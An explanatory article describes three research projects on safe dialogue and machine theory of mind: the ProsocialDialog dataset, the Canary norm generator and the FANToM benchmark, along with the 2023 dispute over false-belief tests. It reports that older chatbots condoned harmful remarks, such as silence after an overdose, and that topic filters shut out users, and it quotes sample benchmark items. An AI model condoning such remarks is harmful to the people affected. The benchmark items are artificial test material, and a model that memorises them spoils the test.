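# ProsocialDialog, Canary and FANToM: work on safe dialogue and machine theory of mind from Seoul National University and AI2

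## Who did this work, and which two problems did it take on?

ProsocialDialog, Canary and FANToM are three pieces of research on dialogue agents, or chatbots. ProsocialDialog, from 2022, is a dataset of conversations in which one speaker says something troubling and the other responds by appealing to everyday social norms. Canary is a model trained on that dataset that outputs the norm relevant to a conversation. FANToM, from 2023, is a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) that measures whether a program can track who knows what as people join and leave a conversation.

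Both projects concern whether a conversational system responds to the people in a conversation or only to the words. A chatbot can match the tone of a confession while disregarding the person who was harmed. It can also treat someone who stepped out for coffee as if they had heard what was said while they were gone. These failures are easy to miss because the text may still read smoothly. The researchers built ProsocialDialog to change how chatbots behave and FANToM to measure what language models can do.

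### The people

Hyunwoo Kim led both projects. Kim studied psychology and computer science at Yonsei University in Korea, then earned a doctorate at Seoul National University under Gunhee Kim, who runs the Vision and Learning Lab there. Kim also worked at the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle. From here on, "Kim" alone means Hyunwoo Kim.

This work was a collaboration between the Seoul lab and researchers at other institutions. *ProsocialDialog*, by Kim, Yu and colleagues (2022), has eight authors, and only the two Kims give Seoul National University as an affiliation. Youngjae Yu of AI2 shares first authorship. *FANToM*, by Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2023), has seven authors. Four people worked on both papers: the two Kims, Yejin Choi of AI2 and the University of Washington, and Maarten Sap of AI2 and Carnegie Mellon University. A programme of the US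 defence research agency DARPA and Korean government grants to the two Kims helped fund both papers.

The Seoul researchers had worked on dialogue before these projects. Seoul National University's page on Hyunwoo Kim lists a 2020 paper on keeping a chatbot's persona consistent and a 2021 paper on empathetic replies. Both drew on pragmatics, the study of how people use language with a listener in mind.

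Since then Kim, rather than the lab, has continued this line of work. By late 2025 Kim was a postdoctoral researcher with Choi at the chipmaker NVIDIA and was about to become an assistant professor at KAIST, a Korean research university, according to the biography posted by Kim's Computation & Cognition Lab. The publication list at KAIST includes several more papers on theory of mind. The 2025 and 2026 papers listed by Seoul National University's Vision and Learning Lab are mostly about vision and multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text. None has dialogue safety or theory of mind in its title.

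### Chatbots that went along with anything

By 2022 most chatbots ran on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word. It writes by making this prediction over and over. Developers had two main ways of turning a language model into a conversation partner. They could fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as recorded conversations. Or they could leave the model unchanged and describe the part it should play in a prompt, the text that a model receives and then continues or answers.

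Chatbots of both kinds had trouble with remarks that called for an objection. Kim and colleagues open the ProsocialDialog paper with a user who says they saw someone overdose and told nobody. They gave this remark to OpenAI's GPT-3 and Meta's BlenderBot and OPT, and all three condoned the user's silence. One example is too little to establish how often this happened, but it does show that the problem was not limited to a single product.

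Kim and colleagues mainly blamed the training data. They ran a sentiment classifier, a program that sorts text by emotional tone, on the large dialogue datasets then in use and found them mostly agreeable, with few negative utterances. The conversations feature strangers getting acquainted, or one person consoling another. A model trained on them sees very few objections, so it has little to imitate when it should object.

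Dialogue models also learned to agree from rude conversations online. For *Just Say No* (2021), Ashutosh Baheti, Sap and two co-authors collected 2,000 conversations from the discussion site Reddit, added replies from two dialogue models, and had crowdworkers mark which replies were offensive and which agreed with what came before. Reddit users agreed much more with offensive remarks than with other ones, perhaps because like-minded people gather in the same forums, and the models had learned to do the same. BlenderBot's underlying model had also learned from Reddit, so a chatbot could come to condone bad behaviour from either polite or rude data, for nearly opposite reasons. Baheti and colleagues found that fine-tuning on safe, neutral replies helped to some extent, but a neutral reply to the overdose remark would still not address the problem.

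Developers usually kept the chatbot out of such conversations. They trained a separate classifier to label text as safe or unsafe, sometimes with a third category in between. When the classifier flagged a conversation, the system replaced the model's reply with a stock line such as "Do you want to talk about something else?" Other teams had the chatbot apologise.

Kim and colleagues raise two objections to the stock line. First, it breaks the flow of the conversation and teaches nothing to the person who made the remark. Second, it can shut out people who have said nothing wrong. A filter that reacts to the subject of a message will tend to catch talk about race or gender whether the speaker is insulting a minority or describing their own experience as a member of one. A user who meets the same change of subject every time may reasonably conclude that the system is not meant for them. Kim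 and colleagues base this second objection on earlier writing about social exclusion and did not measure how often filters made this mistake. The argument doesn't depend on a high rate, though, because the harm falls on the same groups each time.

Developers lacked a large collection of conversations in which someone responds well to a troubling remark. ProsocialDialog was an attempt to supply one.

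### Theory of mind and Sally's marble

The problem behind FANToM comes from psychology. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge and intentions to others and to keep them apart from one's own. Psychologists look for it in children using false-belief tests. The best known is a short story about two girls, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. Psychologists then ask the child where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back.

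Sally will look in the basket, because she did not see Anne move the marble to the box. The test works only because Sally is wrong. If Anne had left the marble in place, a child could have answered correctly by reporting its location, without thinking about Sally. The story therefore needs an information asymmetry, in which some participants know something that others missed. Examiners also ask where the marble really is and where it was at the beginning, to tell a child who misjudges Sally from one who lost track of the story. When Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith ran the test in 1985, 23 of 27 typically developing children passed. Children under four mostly choose the box.

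A harder version of the test uses a second-order question about where Anne thinks Sally will look, which involves a belief about another belief. Another version, the "unexpected contents" or Smarties test (named after the sweets used in the original), replaces the moved object with a misleading container. The question is what someone who has seen only the label will believe is inside.

People rely on this ability whenever they talk, since what is worth saying depends on what the listener already knows. In *Neural Theory-of-Mind?*, Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2022) argued that software used for tutoring, counselling or help around the house would need something like it too, and they tested whether GPT-3 had it. Their test stories followed the Sally-Anne pattern, with a rule-based program choosing the people, objects and containers, and every question had two possible answers. The model scored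 between 90 and 100 per cent on questions about where an object was, but at most 60 per cent on questions about where a character thought it was, when guessing would give 50. Larger versions did only slightly better than small ones, and Sap and colleagues doubted that more scale was the best way forward.

### The dispute of 2023

Four months later Michal Kosinski of Stanford University reported nearly the opposite in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023). He gave a series of models 40 false-belief tasks, half with moved objects and half with mislabelled containers. In one task, Sam finds a bag full of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and cannot see inside. When GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had released in November 2022, had to complete a sentence about what Sam believes the bag contains, it gave "chocolate" a probability of 99 per cent. It completed a sentence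 about the real contents with "popcorn".

GPT-3.5 solved all 20 of the moved-object tasks and 17 of the 20 container tasks, a performance Kosinski compared to that of nine-year-olds. Models from before 2022 solved few or none. Kosinski argued that human writing is full of people who believe different things, so a program that learns to predict such writing would benefit from representing beliefs, even if nobody designed it to.

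Kosinski had tried to rule out simpler explanations. Research assistants who did not know the hypothesis wrote new stories, in case the old ones were in the models' training data. A task counted as solved only if the model correctly answered three questions about a story and three more about a reversed version, with popcorn and chocolate swapped. The model did badly when the words of a story were shuffled, so word counts alone did not reveal the answer. Kosinski concluded that either the models have something like theory of mind, or the tests can be passed without it, in which case psychologists should ask what decades of results on children measured.

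Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard University, replied within the same month with *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), which changed small details in Kosinski's stories that ought to change the answer. If the bag is transparent, Sam can see the popcorn, yet GPT-3.5 still completed the sentence about her belief with "chocolate", with a probability of 95 per cent. The probability was 98 per cent when the story said that Sam cannot read, and 87 per cent when Sam had filled the bag and written the label herself. In a story about a cat, the model predicted that the man who had moved the cat would think it was still in its old place.

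These results fit a model that had learned how such stories usually go, with a misleading label at the start and a mistaken person at the end. Kosinski used new names and objects as a safeguard, but they don't rule this out, because the pattern stays the same when they change. However, with the transparent bag, the model answered a second, less direct question correctly, and Ullman allows that some of the errors may come from a poor grasp of physical scenes instead of minds. Still, Ullman's comparison with arithmetic is persuasive. If a program gets a hundred small multiplications right and fails completely on a larger one, it makes more sense to guess that it memorised the small ones than to average its scores.

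Ullman also rejected the dilemma, arguing that a false-belief test can be good evidence about a child but poor evidence about a machine, because we know other things about children, including that they have read far less text. That seems right, although it has the awkward consequence that no score on such a test could by itself settle whether a machine has theory of mind.

In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, and researchers at Microsoft credited it with a very advanced level of theory of mind. In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) pointed out that the researchers had based this on ten examples. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do sums but was picking up hints from its owner. Shapira, Levy and colleagues tested 15 models on six kinds of task and expanded Ullman's alterations into a larger set. GPT-4 scored 97.5 per cent on Kosinski's original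 moved-object stories and zero on versions with transparent containers. A drop that large is not noise, though the exact percentages deserve little weight because there were few altered stories.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that this is because writers seldom mention that a label is accurate or that a character knows where the cat is, so text that mentions someone's belief tends to be about a false one. They add that nobody outside the companies could check whether the ability had "emerged", since the training data were secret.

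The dispute extended to how much help a model may have. Chain-of-thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer, often raises scores, and an instruction as short as "let's think step by step" can prompt it. Shapira and colleagues warn that such methods can also reveal the structure of the task, much as the owner's hints guided the horse. Fine-tuning a model on examples of a test raises a similar doubt, because the model may learn little beyond the format of the questions.

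Sap and Choi co-wrote both that paper and the sceptical one from 2022, so the FANToM team was not neutral on the question when it began. Kim and colleagues say they do not believe current language models have an actual theory of mind. Their criticism of the existing tests holds regardless of that view. In *Does GPT-4 have theory of mind capabilities?*, a post on AI2's website, Kim (2023) identifies two faults. The first is that the famous tests were probably in the models' training data. The second is that a short story is a summary, so its writer may mention that Carlos was not looking when the apple moved and give away the inference the test should require. People in real conversations rarely announce what they have failed to notice, so FANToM's questions are about conversations instead of stories.

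## How do ProsocialDialog and Canary steer a chatbot, and did replies improve?

Each norm in ProsocialDialog is a one-sentence rule of thumb, such as "You should look out for others". A model trained on the dataset can write a whole objection, as Prost does, or write only the rule and pass it to another chatbot, as Canary does. When crowdworkers compared replies in 2022, they clearly preferred both methods to GPT-3 on its own. The chatbots all date from 2020 to 2022, so the results are a poor guide to current ones.

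### One conversation, step by step

ProsocialDialog contains 58,137 conversations, including the one opened by the user who saw an overdose and told nobody. The opening messages come from three older collections, with 62 per cent from Social Chemistry. *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) gathered 104,000 one-sentence situations from Reddit, the Dear Abby advice column and a set of short stories, and crowdworkers wrote 292,000 rules of thumb about them. Kim and colleagues kept the 36,000 situations where a rule applied to the writer and there was social pressure against the action. They also took 9,700 short scenarios from ETHICS, a test of moral judgement for language models, using only those labelled as wrong. The Social Bias Inference Corpus supplied 12,000 prejudiced posts from Reddit, Twitter and hate sites.

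Many of these entries are fragments, such as "not getting treatment for my sick child", so GPT-3 rewrote them as things a person might say. It also drafted the next two turns, one for each speaker. In one dialogue, the listener asks the troubling speaker why they hadn't told anyone about an overdose, and the speaker answers that junkies are all criminals anyway.

A crowdworker then took over as the listener and began by choosing one or two rules. For a Social Chemistry opener, the worker saw the rules that came with the situation. For an ETHICS opener, a model suggested five rules. For a prejudiced post, the suggested rule was "It's wrong to think" followed by the stereotype behind the post. Workers could also write their own rules, and these outnumber the chosen ones six to four.

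The worker then wrote a reply based on the rules. In the overdose conversation, the rule was that it's important to help others in need. The worker acknowledges how terrifying the scene must have been, tells the user they had a responsibility to help, and warns that other people would think badly of their silence. Workers had been told to show empathy and to persuade instead of giving orders, because research suggests that people take criticism better that way.

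GPT-3 answered that it couldn't go around helping everyone who overdoses. A worker replied that calling 911 is not too much to ask, and the conversation ended at the maximum of six turns. The rule determines which part of a remark the reply addresses, so here neither reply disputes the insulting claim that drug users are criminals.

Kim and colleagues had GPT-3 play the speaker who makes troubling remarks, partly because a model could produce them at scale. They also thought it unethical to have people write spiteful or dangerous remarks for hours, which could harm them. GPT-3 suited the role because it tends to continue a conversation in whatever vein it started, which is the weakness the project was meant to address. Workers still had to read what it wrote, so the team excluded minors, warned the others in advance and let them return anything that upset them. The drawback is that GPT-3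 wrote the stubborn speaker's lines in every conversation, and real people may defend themselves differently.

GPT-3 also lost track of the conversation at times, and some workers wrote replies that were harsh or accusatory. The team therefore had workers correct at least one utterance per dialogue in each round. Three workers then checked every finished dialogue, and 13.9 per cent of the dialogues drew an objection from at least one of them. The team revised all of these, then revised the 3.5 per cent in which a second check found problems. The final dataset has 331,362 utterances and 160,295 distinct rules.

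### Labels for what the chatbot should do next

Three workers also labelled each of the troubling speaker's turns as "casual", "needs caution" or "needs intervention", taking into account the conversation so far. The labels describe what the situation requires of the chatbot, not whether the content is bad. A user with chest pains has said nothing objectionable but needs a doctor more than a chatbot's reply, so the label is "needs intervention". A user who mentions belonging to a minority needs no special handling, so the label is "casual", even though a filter that reacts to topics might block the message. The overdose remark is labelled "needs caution", presumably because the emergency was over.

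Kim and colleagues combined the three votes into five labels. A turn is "casual" only if all three workers say so. One vote for caution makes it "possibly needs caution", two make it "probably needs caution", and three make it "needs caution". A single vote for intervention overrides the others, because missing an emergency is worse than a false alarm. In a sample record published with the data, a speaker considers threatening a classmate. One worker voted for caution and two for intervention, and each gave a one-sentence reason.

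Under this scheme 13 per cent of turns are labelled "needs intervention", while a majority vote would give 6 per cent. About half of those labels therefore rest on one worker's opinion. That is defensible for emergencies, but a model trained on the labels will learn to flag cases that most people would not. In some conversations the label goes from "needs caution" back to "casual" once the speaker accepts the criticism. It never goes from "needs intervention" to "casual", because the instructions told workers that a chatbot's reply cannot resolve such situations.

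Agreement between workers was moderate. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.49, meaning that workers disagreed about half as often as chance would predict. Kim and colleagues call this good agreement, which is generous, but the score is normal for judgements of this kind. *NLPositionality* (Santy, Liang and colleagues, 2023) found an alpha of 0.51 among people from English-speaking countries who were judging how acceptable everyday actions are. This disagreement also limits how accurate a model can appear, since one different vote is often enough to change the correct answer.

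### Whose norms are these?

Kim and colleagues limited the 212 workers to residents of the United States and Canada because norms differ between cultures. Most of the workers answered an optional survey, in which 73 per cent identified as white, 62 per cent leaned liberal, 20 per cent leaned conservative and 62 per cent had no religion. The make-up of the group matters more for rules about family duties, religion or sex than for advice nearly everyone would agree on, such as calling an ambulance.

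Santy, Sap and colleagues measured this kind of bias in Social Chemistry. They had 612 volunteers from many countries judge 300 of its situations, then compared each group's average ratings with the dataset's labels. The correlation, where 1 would be a perfect match, was 0.76 for people from English-speaking countries and 0.54 for people from African and Islamic ones. People from the countries classed as Confucian reached 0.75, so the division is not simply between the West and everyone else. Some of the lower figures come from groups that gave few ratings, which makes their averages noisier and reduces the correlation.

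A more varied workforce would help, but the rules themselves would still often conflict, because Forbes and colleagues wrote them as descriptions of what people think. For a person who punches a friend who stole from them, one rule says that injuring people is unacceptable and another that it's OK to want revenge. In ProsocialDialog, a worker picks one or two rules and the reply urges the user to follow them, which turns descriptions of opinion into advice and removes much of the disagreement. *The Moral Integrity Corpus* (2022), a similar collection of rules about chatbots' replies, warns that moral judgements are not universal and that several competing ones may apply at once. One remedy is to keep the disagreement in the data. DICES, a dataset of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, records how votes are distributed across demographic groups, according to its description in the catalogue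 of the machine-learning library TensorFlow.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their rules are mainly American and cover only a subset of American norms, and they warn that replies based on them could be unacceptable in other places or later years. They answer that the rules can be replaced. Because each reply in the data follows from a written rule, a chatbot trained on it should be able to follow a different rule when given one. That is plausible, but their experiments use rules from the same North American sources, so they don't show how well this works with rules from elsewhere.

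### Canary writes the rule and Prost writes the reply

Canary is a version of T5-large, a language model that takes in one text and produces another. It reads the conversation and writes a safety label, followed by one or more rules unless the label is "casual". In the paper's notation, it learns p(s, r | c), the probability of a label s and rules r given the context c. Because the label comes first, the model computes this as p(s | c) × p(r | s, c), so the rules depend on both the label and the conversation. Training makes the workers' labels and rules more probable.

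The researchers steer a chatbot by inserting Canary's rule into its prompt. The prompt describes a conversation between two speakers in which the second is trying to gently explain the rule. The chatbot writes the second speaker's reply. After the overdose remark, for example, it would have to explain that you shouldn't let someone overdose without telling anyone.

Kim and colleagues prefer rules to an "unsafe" label alone because a rule explains what is wrong and gives the reply a purpose. Canary is separate from the chatbot, so the chatbot needs no retraining and the method works even on a model that only its owner can modify. The separation also lets a developer read the rule before the chatbot uses it and replace it if it is wrong.

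Prost writes replies itself, without a separate model to guide it. It has 2.7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and shares its base model with BlenderBot. One version writes only the reply, and the other also writes a rule. Kim and colleagues trained both versions on the guiding speaker's side of ProsocialDialog and on six ordinary dialogue datasets. They added the ordinary conversations because a chatbot trained on ProsocialDialog alone could become too negative. On those six datasets, Prost predicted people's replies about as well as its fine-tuned base model did. This is mildly reassuring, but the measure doesn't show how often Prost lectured someone who had done nothing wrong. Kim and colleagues now recommend a later model, COSMO, instead.

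### How accurate was Canary?

The team trained three versions of Canary, each starting from a model already trained on moral judgements. The best started from Delphi, which was trained on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations. It labelled 77.1 per cent of test cases correctly, against 73.4 per cent for a plain T5 fine-tuned on the same conversations. A program that always answered "needs caution" would be right about 42 per cent of the time, if the test cases have the same mix of labels as the full dataset.

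Most of the improvement seems to come from Delphi. The version that started from Social Chemistry scored 73.1 per cent, slightly below plain T5, and the one that started from *The Moral Integrity Corpus* scored 74.0. Santy and colleagues also found that Delphi matched the views of young, college-educated people and those from English-speaking countries fairly well, though less closely than Social Chemistry did. The best version of Canary therefore draws similar norms from two sources.

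Nearly a quarter of Canary's labels were still wrong. Some errors are trivial, such as "possibly needs caution" in place of "probably needs caution", and others could be missed emergencies or false alarms about harmless talk, but accuracy gives them all equal weight. To reduce false alarms, Kim and colleagues added conversations from three ordinary dialogue datasets to Canary's training data, labeled "casual".

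The quality of the rules is harder to judge. The team compared Canary's rules with the workers' using F1, a score from 0 to 100 for how many words two texts share. The Delphi version scored 43.3 and the plain T5 version 38.9. But two good rules can share few words. In the overdose conversation, the worker's last reply follows one rule about calling 911 and another about looking out for others, and they share little beyond "you should". Neither a low score nor a high one therefore proves whether a rule is relevant. An irrelevant rule can do real damage in this design, because the chatbot is prompted to explain it regardless.

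### Which replies did people prefer?

To evaluate Prost, the team sampled 400 test examples and showed crowdworkers two replies to each, from different models. The crowdworkers chose the better reply, or marked a tie, on prosociality, engagement, respect, coherence and overall quality. The table gives the percentages for the version of Prost that also generates a rule.

| Prost compared with | Overall: Prost / tie / other | Prosociality: Prost / tie / other |
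|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 75.2 / 14.1 / 10.7 | 63.4 / 27.3 / 9.3 |
| Instruct GPT-3 | 59.1 / 20.7 / 20.2 | 51.9 / 36.2 / 11.9 |
| DialoGPT, trained on the same data | 40.2 / 39.9 / 19.8 | 28.3 / 61.0 / 10.5 |
| Prost without rules | 29.6 / 48.3 / 21.9 | 17.1 / 69.8 / 12.9 |

Instruct GPT-3 is a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained further, on people's example answers and ratings, to follow instructions. Prost beat both models by a wide margin, but as Kim and colleagues point out, only Prost had trained on ProsocialDialog. DialoGPT, an older chatbot, is a fairer comparison because it had the same training data as Prost. Prost still won, but most judgements of prosociality were ties. This suggests that the dataset improved the replies more than anything particular to Prost did. Having Prost write a rule as well as a reply helped a little overall, though the four-point gap on prosociality could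 be chance.

The question about prosociality also favoured Prost. Judges chose which reply better implied that the other speaker should behave ethically and follow social norms, and Prost had learned to do this from the workers' replies. The judges and the people who wrote the data all came from the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk. The judges were rating replies to someone else, so their preferences don't show whether a person who had kept quiet about an overdose would listen.

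To test Canary, the team took 600 examples from ProsocialDialog that it had labelled as needing caution or intervention, and had GPT-3 and Instruct GPT-3 reply with and without Canary's rules. Judges preferred the replies with rules two to three times as often as those without, both on prosociality and overall. GPT-3 with Canary did about as well overall as Instruct GPT-3 without it, and better on prosociality. This result is more impressive because neither model had trained on the dataset, and adding a few words to the prompt made up for much of OpenAI's additional training of Instruct GPT-3.

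It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the rules themselves. The prompts with rules also described the speaker as being gentle and trying to explain something, while the plain prompts did not. A fairer comparison would have included a prompt for a kind and ethical reply that didn't name a rule. The sample comes from a dataset built around bad behaviour and leaves out every conversation that Canary classified as casual, so it provides little evidence about what happens when Canary wrongly flags ordinary conversation.

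### Toxic remarks from Reddit

The team also tested Prost on remarks written by people, using the 2,000 Reddit conversations in ToxiChat, which Prost had not trained on. Baheti and colleagues, who collected ToxiChat, had hoped for chatbots that could answer offensive remarks with "non-toxic counter-speech", as The Next Web (2021) reported. This time automatic classifiers judged whether each reply was offensive and whether it agreed with the remark before it.

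Prost with rules disagreed with 38.7 per cent of the remarks, compared with 14.8 per cent for Prost without rules, 11.2 per cent for GPT-3 and 3.3 per cent for Instruct GPT-3. Instruct GPT-3 also rarely agreed, and about 90 per cent of its replies were neutral. The newer version of BlenderBot was even more neutral. Developers had largely stopped their chatbots from endorsing such remarks, but the chatbots still rarely objected to them.

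However, the classifier marked 19.3 per cent of the replies from Prost with rules as offensive, compared with 6.0 per cent without rules and 2.7 per cent for Instruct GPT-3. Kim and colleagues suggest that the classifier made errors. A rule such as "It's not right to think gay people are animals" repeats the insult to reject it, and a classifier that associates certain words with offence may not account for the "not".

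A separate check against a list of bad words is consistent with this. It ignores context, and it flagged 13.3 per cent of replies generated with rules and 4.7 per cent of those generated without. But the same pattern would appear if some of the replies really were offensive, and the team reports no human check of the flagged ones. The explanation also casts some doubt on the better result, because the classifier that counted disagreement was built on DialoGPT, like the one that counted offence. If one mishandles negation, the other may too. Having people read a few hundred of the replies would have helped settle both questions.

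## How does FANToM test who knows what, and what did it find in 2023?

FANToM tests whether a model's answers account for what a person missed after leaving a conversation. The benchmark has six kinds of question about the same missed fact, because a model that tracks who knows what should get all six right. In 2023, graduate students passed 87.5 per cent of the question sets they tried. GPT-4 passed 26.6 per cent at best, and an open model trained on the benchmark passed 53.7 per cent.

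### One missed fact, six questions

FANToM opens with an example in which Kailey goes to get a coffee while Linda, David and Sally keep talking about Linda's new dog. Linda says it is a golden retriever, and nobody repeats the breed when Kailey comes back. Kim and colleagues start with a fact question, "What is the breed of Linda's dog?", which has two answers. The full answer, a golden retriever, draws on everything the group said, while the limited answer draws only on what Kailey heard, which includes nothing about the breed. They then turn the question and its answers into six questions about who knows what.

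| Question type | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Belief, free response | What breed would Kailey think Linda's dog is? | Kailey does not know the breed |
| Belief, choice | The same question with two options | Kailey does not know the breed |
| Answerability, list | Who knows the correct answer to the fact question? | Linda, David, Sally |
| Answerability, yes/no | Does David know the correct answer? | Yes |
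| Information access, list | Linda has a golden retriever. Who knows this? | Linda, David, Sally |
| Information access, yes/no | Linda has a golden retriever. Does Sally know this? | Yes |

For the answerability questions, the model has to work out the breed and then decide who heard it. The information access questions give the breed, so the model only has to decide who heard it.

Kailey doesn't know the breed, but in some sets the absent person forms a false belief. In one conversation, Anna tells Sabrina that she got through hard workouts by remembering why she wanted to get fit. Gina then returns and hears Anna praise upbeat music. According to the answer key, Gina believes the music kept Anna going.

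### Scoring the answers

On the choice question, the model picks between "Kailey does not know the breed" and "Kailey believes Linda has a golden retriever", so random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. On a list question, it must name everyone who knows and nobody else, and it gets no partial credit. It also answers a yes/no question about each character.

Free responses are harder to mark because there are many ways to say that Kailey doesn't know. Kim and colleagues use SentenceBERT, a program that turns a sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that can be treated as a direction in space. Sentences with similar meanings get similar directions, so the cosine of the angle between two embeddings measures how similar the sentences are. The model's reply counts as correct if, by this measure, it is more similar to the answer from Kailey's point of view than to the answer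 from the all-knowing point of view.

A nonsensical reply can pass this test, because one that only repeats a character's name may still be closer to k than to o. Kim and colleagues therefore also report F1, the measure of shared words used in the Canary experiments. For example, with chain-of-thought, the open model Falcon Instruct 40B scored 72.1 per cent on the distance test, better than GPT-4, but its F1 was only 18.4, compared with GPT-4's 44.0. The distance test may also reject good replies. If a model correctly replies that Kailey never heard about the golden retriever, the mention of the breed could bring the reply closer to o.

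The All score is the share of question sets in which a model answers every question type correctly, not counting the free response. The stricter All* score also counts the free response.

### How the team made the conversations

OpenAI's davinci-003 wrote the 256 conversations, in which people who have just met make small talk about topics such as pets or retirement. The team's program chose who would leave and picked one of 64 reasons, such as a coffee break or an expiring parking meter.

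GPT-4 then wrote the questions and answers. Language models had struggled to write theory-of-mind questions directly, so the team gave GPT-4 the conversation in pieces. It wrote the full answer from the part Kailey missed and the limited answer from the part Kailey heard, so it never had to work out who knew what. This mostly avoids the circularity of testing GPT-4 on questions it helped write. The March 2023 version, which helped write the questions, passed only 0.6 per cent of the sets.

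Three crowdworkers read each conversation, and the team revised the ten that at least one worker found incoherent. Workers also checked the answers to the choice questions, and the team removed the question sets they marked as wrong, roughly 8.6 per cent of the total. The finished benchmark has about 10,000 questions.

Each set comes with a short and a full version of the conversation. The short version has only the part where the person leaves and returns, and averages about 14 turns. The full version averages 24.5 turns and covers every subtopic, so the model also has to find the relevant passage.

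### Two criteria from psychology

FANToM's design follows two criteria from the review *What Do Theory-of-Mind Tasks Actually Measure?* (Quesque and Rossetti, 2020). The review found that most classic tests do not require test-takers to represent another person's mental state.

The "non-merging" criterion requires a test to keep the respondent's own mental state separate from the other person's, as the Sally-Anne test does by telling the child, but not Sally, that the marble has moved. FANToM meets the criterion by giving the model the whole conversation, including information that Kailey lacks. The model will be wrong if it answers from that information.

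Lombardi and Lenci (2025), in *Doing Things with Words*, adopt the same criteria but argue that giving a model the full transcript makes it hard to tell whether its answer reflects a character's belief or its own access to the text. In their experiment, each simulated character had a separate memory. Their objection is weak for Kailey, because what Kailey knows and what the model knows lead to different answers. It is stronger for David, because a model that assumed everyone knows what it knows would also answer correctly about him.

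Under the "mentalizing" criterion, no simpler process should explain a correct answer. A task that asks people to recognise joy from laughter fails because it only takes visual recognition. In Quesque and Rossetti's analysis, as described in *The theory of mind construct in adulthood*, the Reading the Mind in the Eyes test fails for a similar reason, while false-belief tasks pass.

For a language model, the simpler process is matching words, so Kim and colleagues made the wrong answers share more words with the conversation than the right ones do. For example, the wrong answer "golden retriever" appears in the transcript, while the correct answer is that Kailey doesn't know. This works against a model that copies from the text, but a model trained on the benchmark could learn to choose whichever option shares fewer words with the conversation.

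### Results from 2023

Kim and colleagues tested thirteen models, all now several generations old. The table gives percentages for the short conversations. The team prompted chain-of-thought reasoning with the usual "step by step" instruction.

| | All | All* | Belief, choice | Answerability, list | Information access, list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate students | 87.5 | not tested | 93.8 | 90.6 | 90.6 |
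| GPT-4, June | 12.3 | 8.2 | 73.3 | 37.8 | 36.4 |
| GPT-4, June, chain-of-thought | 26.6 | 18.4 | 80.6 | 51.1 | 63.6 |
| GPT-4, October | 4.1 | 2.4 | 68.4 | 36.3 | 21.9 |
| GPT-4, October, chain-of-thought | 14.8 | 6.8 | 74.7 | 40.4 | 46.4 |
| ChatGPT, chain-of-thought | 3.7 | 2.1 | 58.5 | 45.5 | 36.1 |
| Flan-T5 XL, fine-tuned | 53.7 | 26.5 | 93.4 | 78.7 | 75.0 |

Without fine-tuning, every open model had an All score below 1 per cent. Flan-T5 XL, an open model from Google, did much better when the team fine-tuned it on some of FANToM's topics and tested it on others. The June and October versions of GPT-4 are both named gpt-4-0613, but the score with chain-of-thought fell by almost half between them, so the name alone is evidently not enough to identify what the team tested.

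### Where the models went wrong

On list questions, models more often named people who had been absent than left out people who had been present. Chain-of-thought reduced the first error, but most models then left out more of the people who did know. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models being more reluctant to name anyone, rather than from better tracking of who was in the room.

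The free responses suggest that models found the relevant fact and repeated it no matter whose belief the question was about. The March version of GPT-4 had the highest score on the fact questions, but only 29.3 per cent of its replies about beliefs passed the distance test. The rest were closer to the all-knowing answer, as one would expect from such copying.

Models scored lower on longer transcripts. When they were given full conversations, the All score fell from 26.6 to 15.4 per cent for the June GPT-4 with chain-of-thought, and from 53.7 to 47.1 per cent for the fine-tuned Flan-T5 XL.

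Most models did better on second-order questions, such as what David thinks Kailey believes about the dog, than on first-order ones. The October GPT-4 scored 63.0 per cent on second-order questions and 49.1 on first-order ones. If it had worked out one belief and then the belief about it, the extra step should have made second-order questions harder. Perhaps mentioning a second person's view hints that somebody missed something, though the experiments don't test this. One exception was ChatGPT with chain-of-thought, which did better on first-order questions.

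### Was the success illusory?

Kim and colleagues say a model has "illusory theory of mind" when it answers one question correctly but fails another that needs the same reasoning. They cite as part of their evidence that models did much better on the choice questions than on the list questions. They treat the list questions as a prerequisite because a model must identify who heard about the dog before it can infer what Kailey believes.

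Some of that gap comes from guessing. A choice question has two possible answers, while a list drawn from four people has fifteen, not counting an empty one. If the June GPT-4 could answer a share x of the choice questions without guessing and guessed the rest, then x + (1 − x)/2 = 0.733, and x is about 47 per cent, much closer to its list scores of 37.8 and 36.4. With chain-of-thought, x is about 61 per cent, between its two list scores. This correction is crude, and x would be higher if the model picked the wrong option more than half the time when it guessed. Even so, much of the gap could come from the question format.

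The lists also require a model to be right about every character. To say what Kailey believes, it only needs to know whether Kailey heard the breed, but to get the list right it must also be correct about Linda, David and Sally. The June version of GPT-4 answered all six question types correctly for 53.2 per cent of individual characters but for only 8.2 per cent of whole sets.

Contradictions about a single character are better evidence. The June GPT-4 gave consistent answers to the answerability and information access questions for only 66.8 per cent of characters. For the other third, its answers conflicted on whether the character knew a given piece of information. It may sometimes have misread the fact question, but a model that reliably tracked who heard what should not contradict itself this often.

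In the project's repository, Kim and colleagues add a control task in which every participant hears the whole conversation. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo had an All score of 18.4 per cent on the control task and 1.6 per cent on the original. The missing information clearly made the questions harder. But the model still failed about four out of five sets in the control task, and forgetting who was absent can't explain those failures because nobody was.

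### How firm is the human score?

Eleven student volunteers solved 32 question sets, one student per set. If each set counted once, the human score of 87.5 per cent is 28 out of 32. The other human scores fit this reading, since 93.8 per cent is 30 out of 32 and 90.6 per cent is 29.

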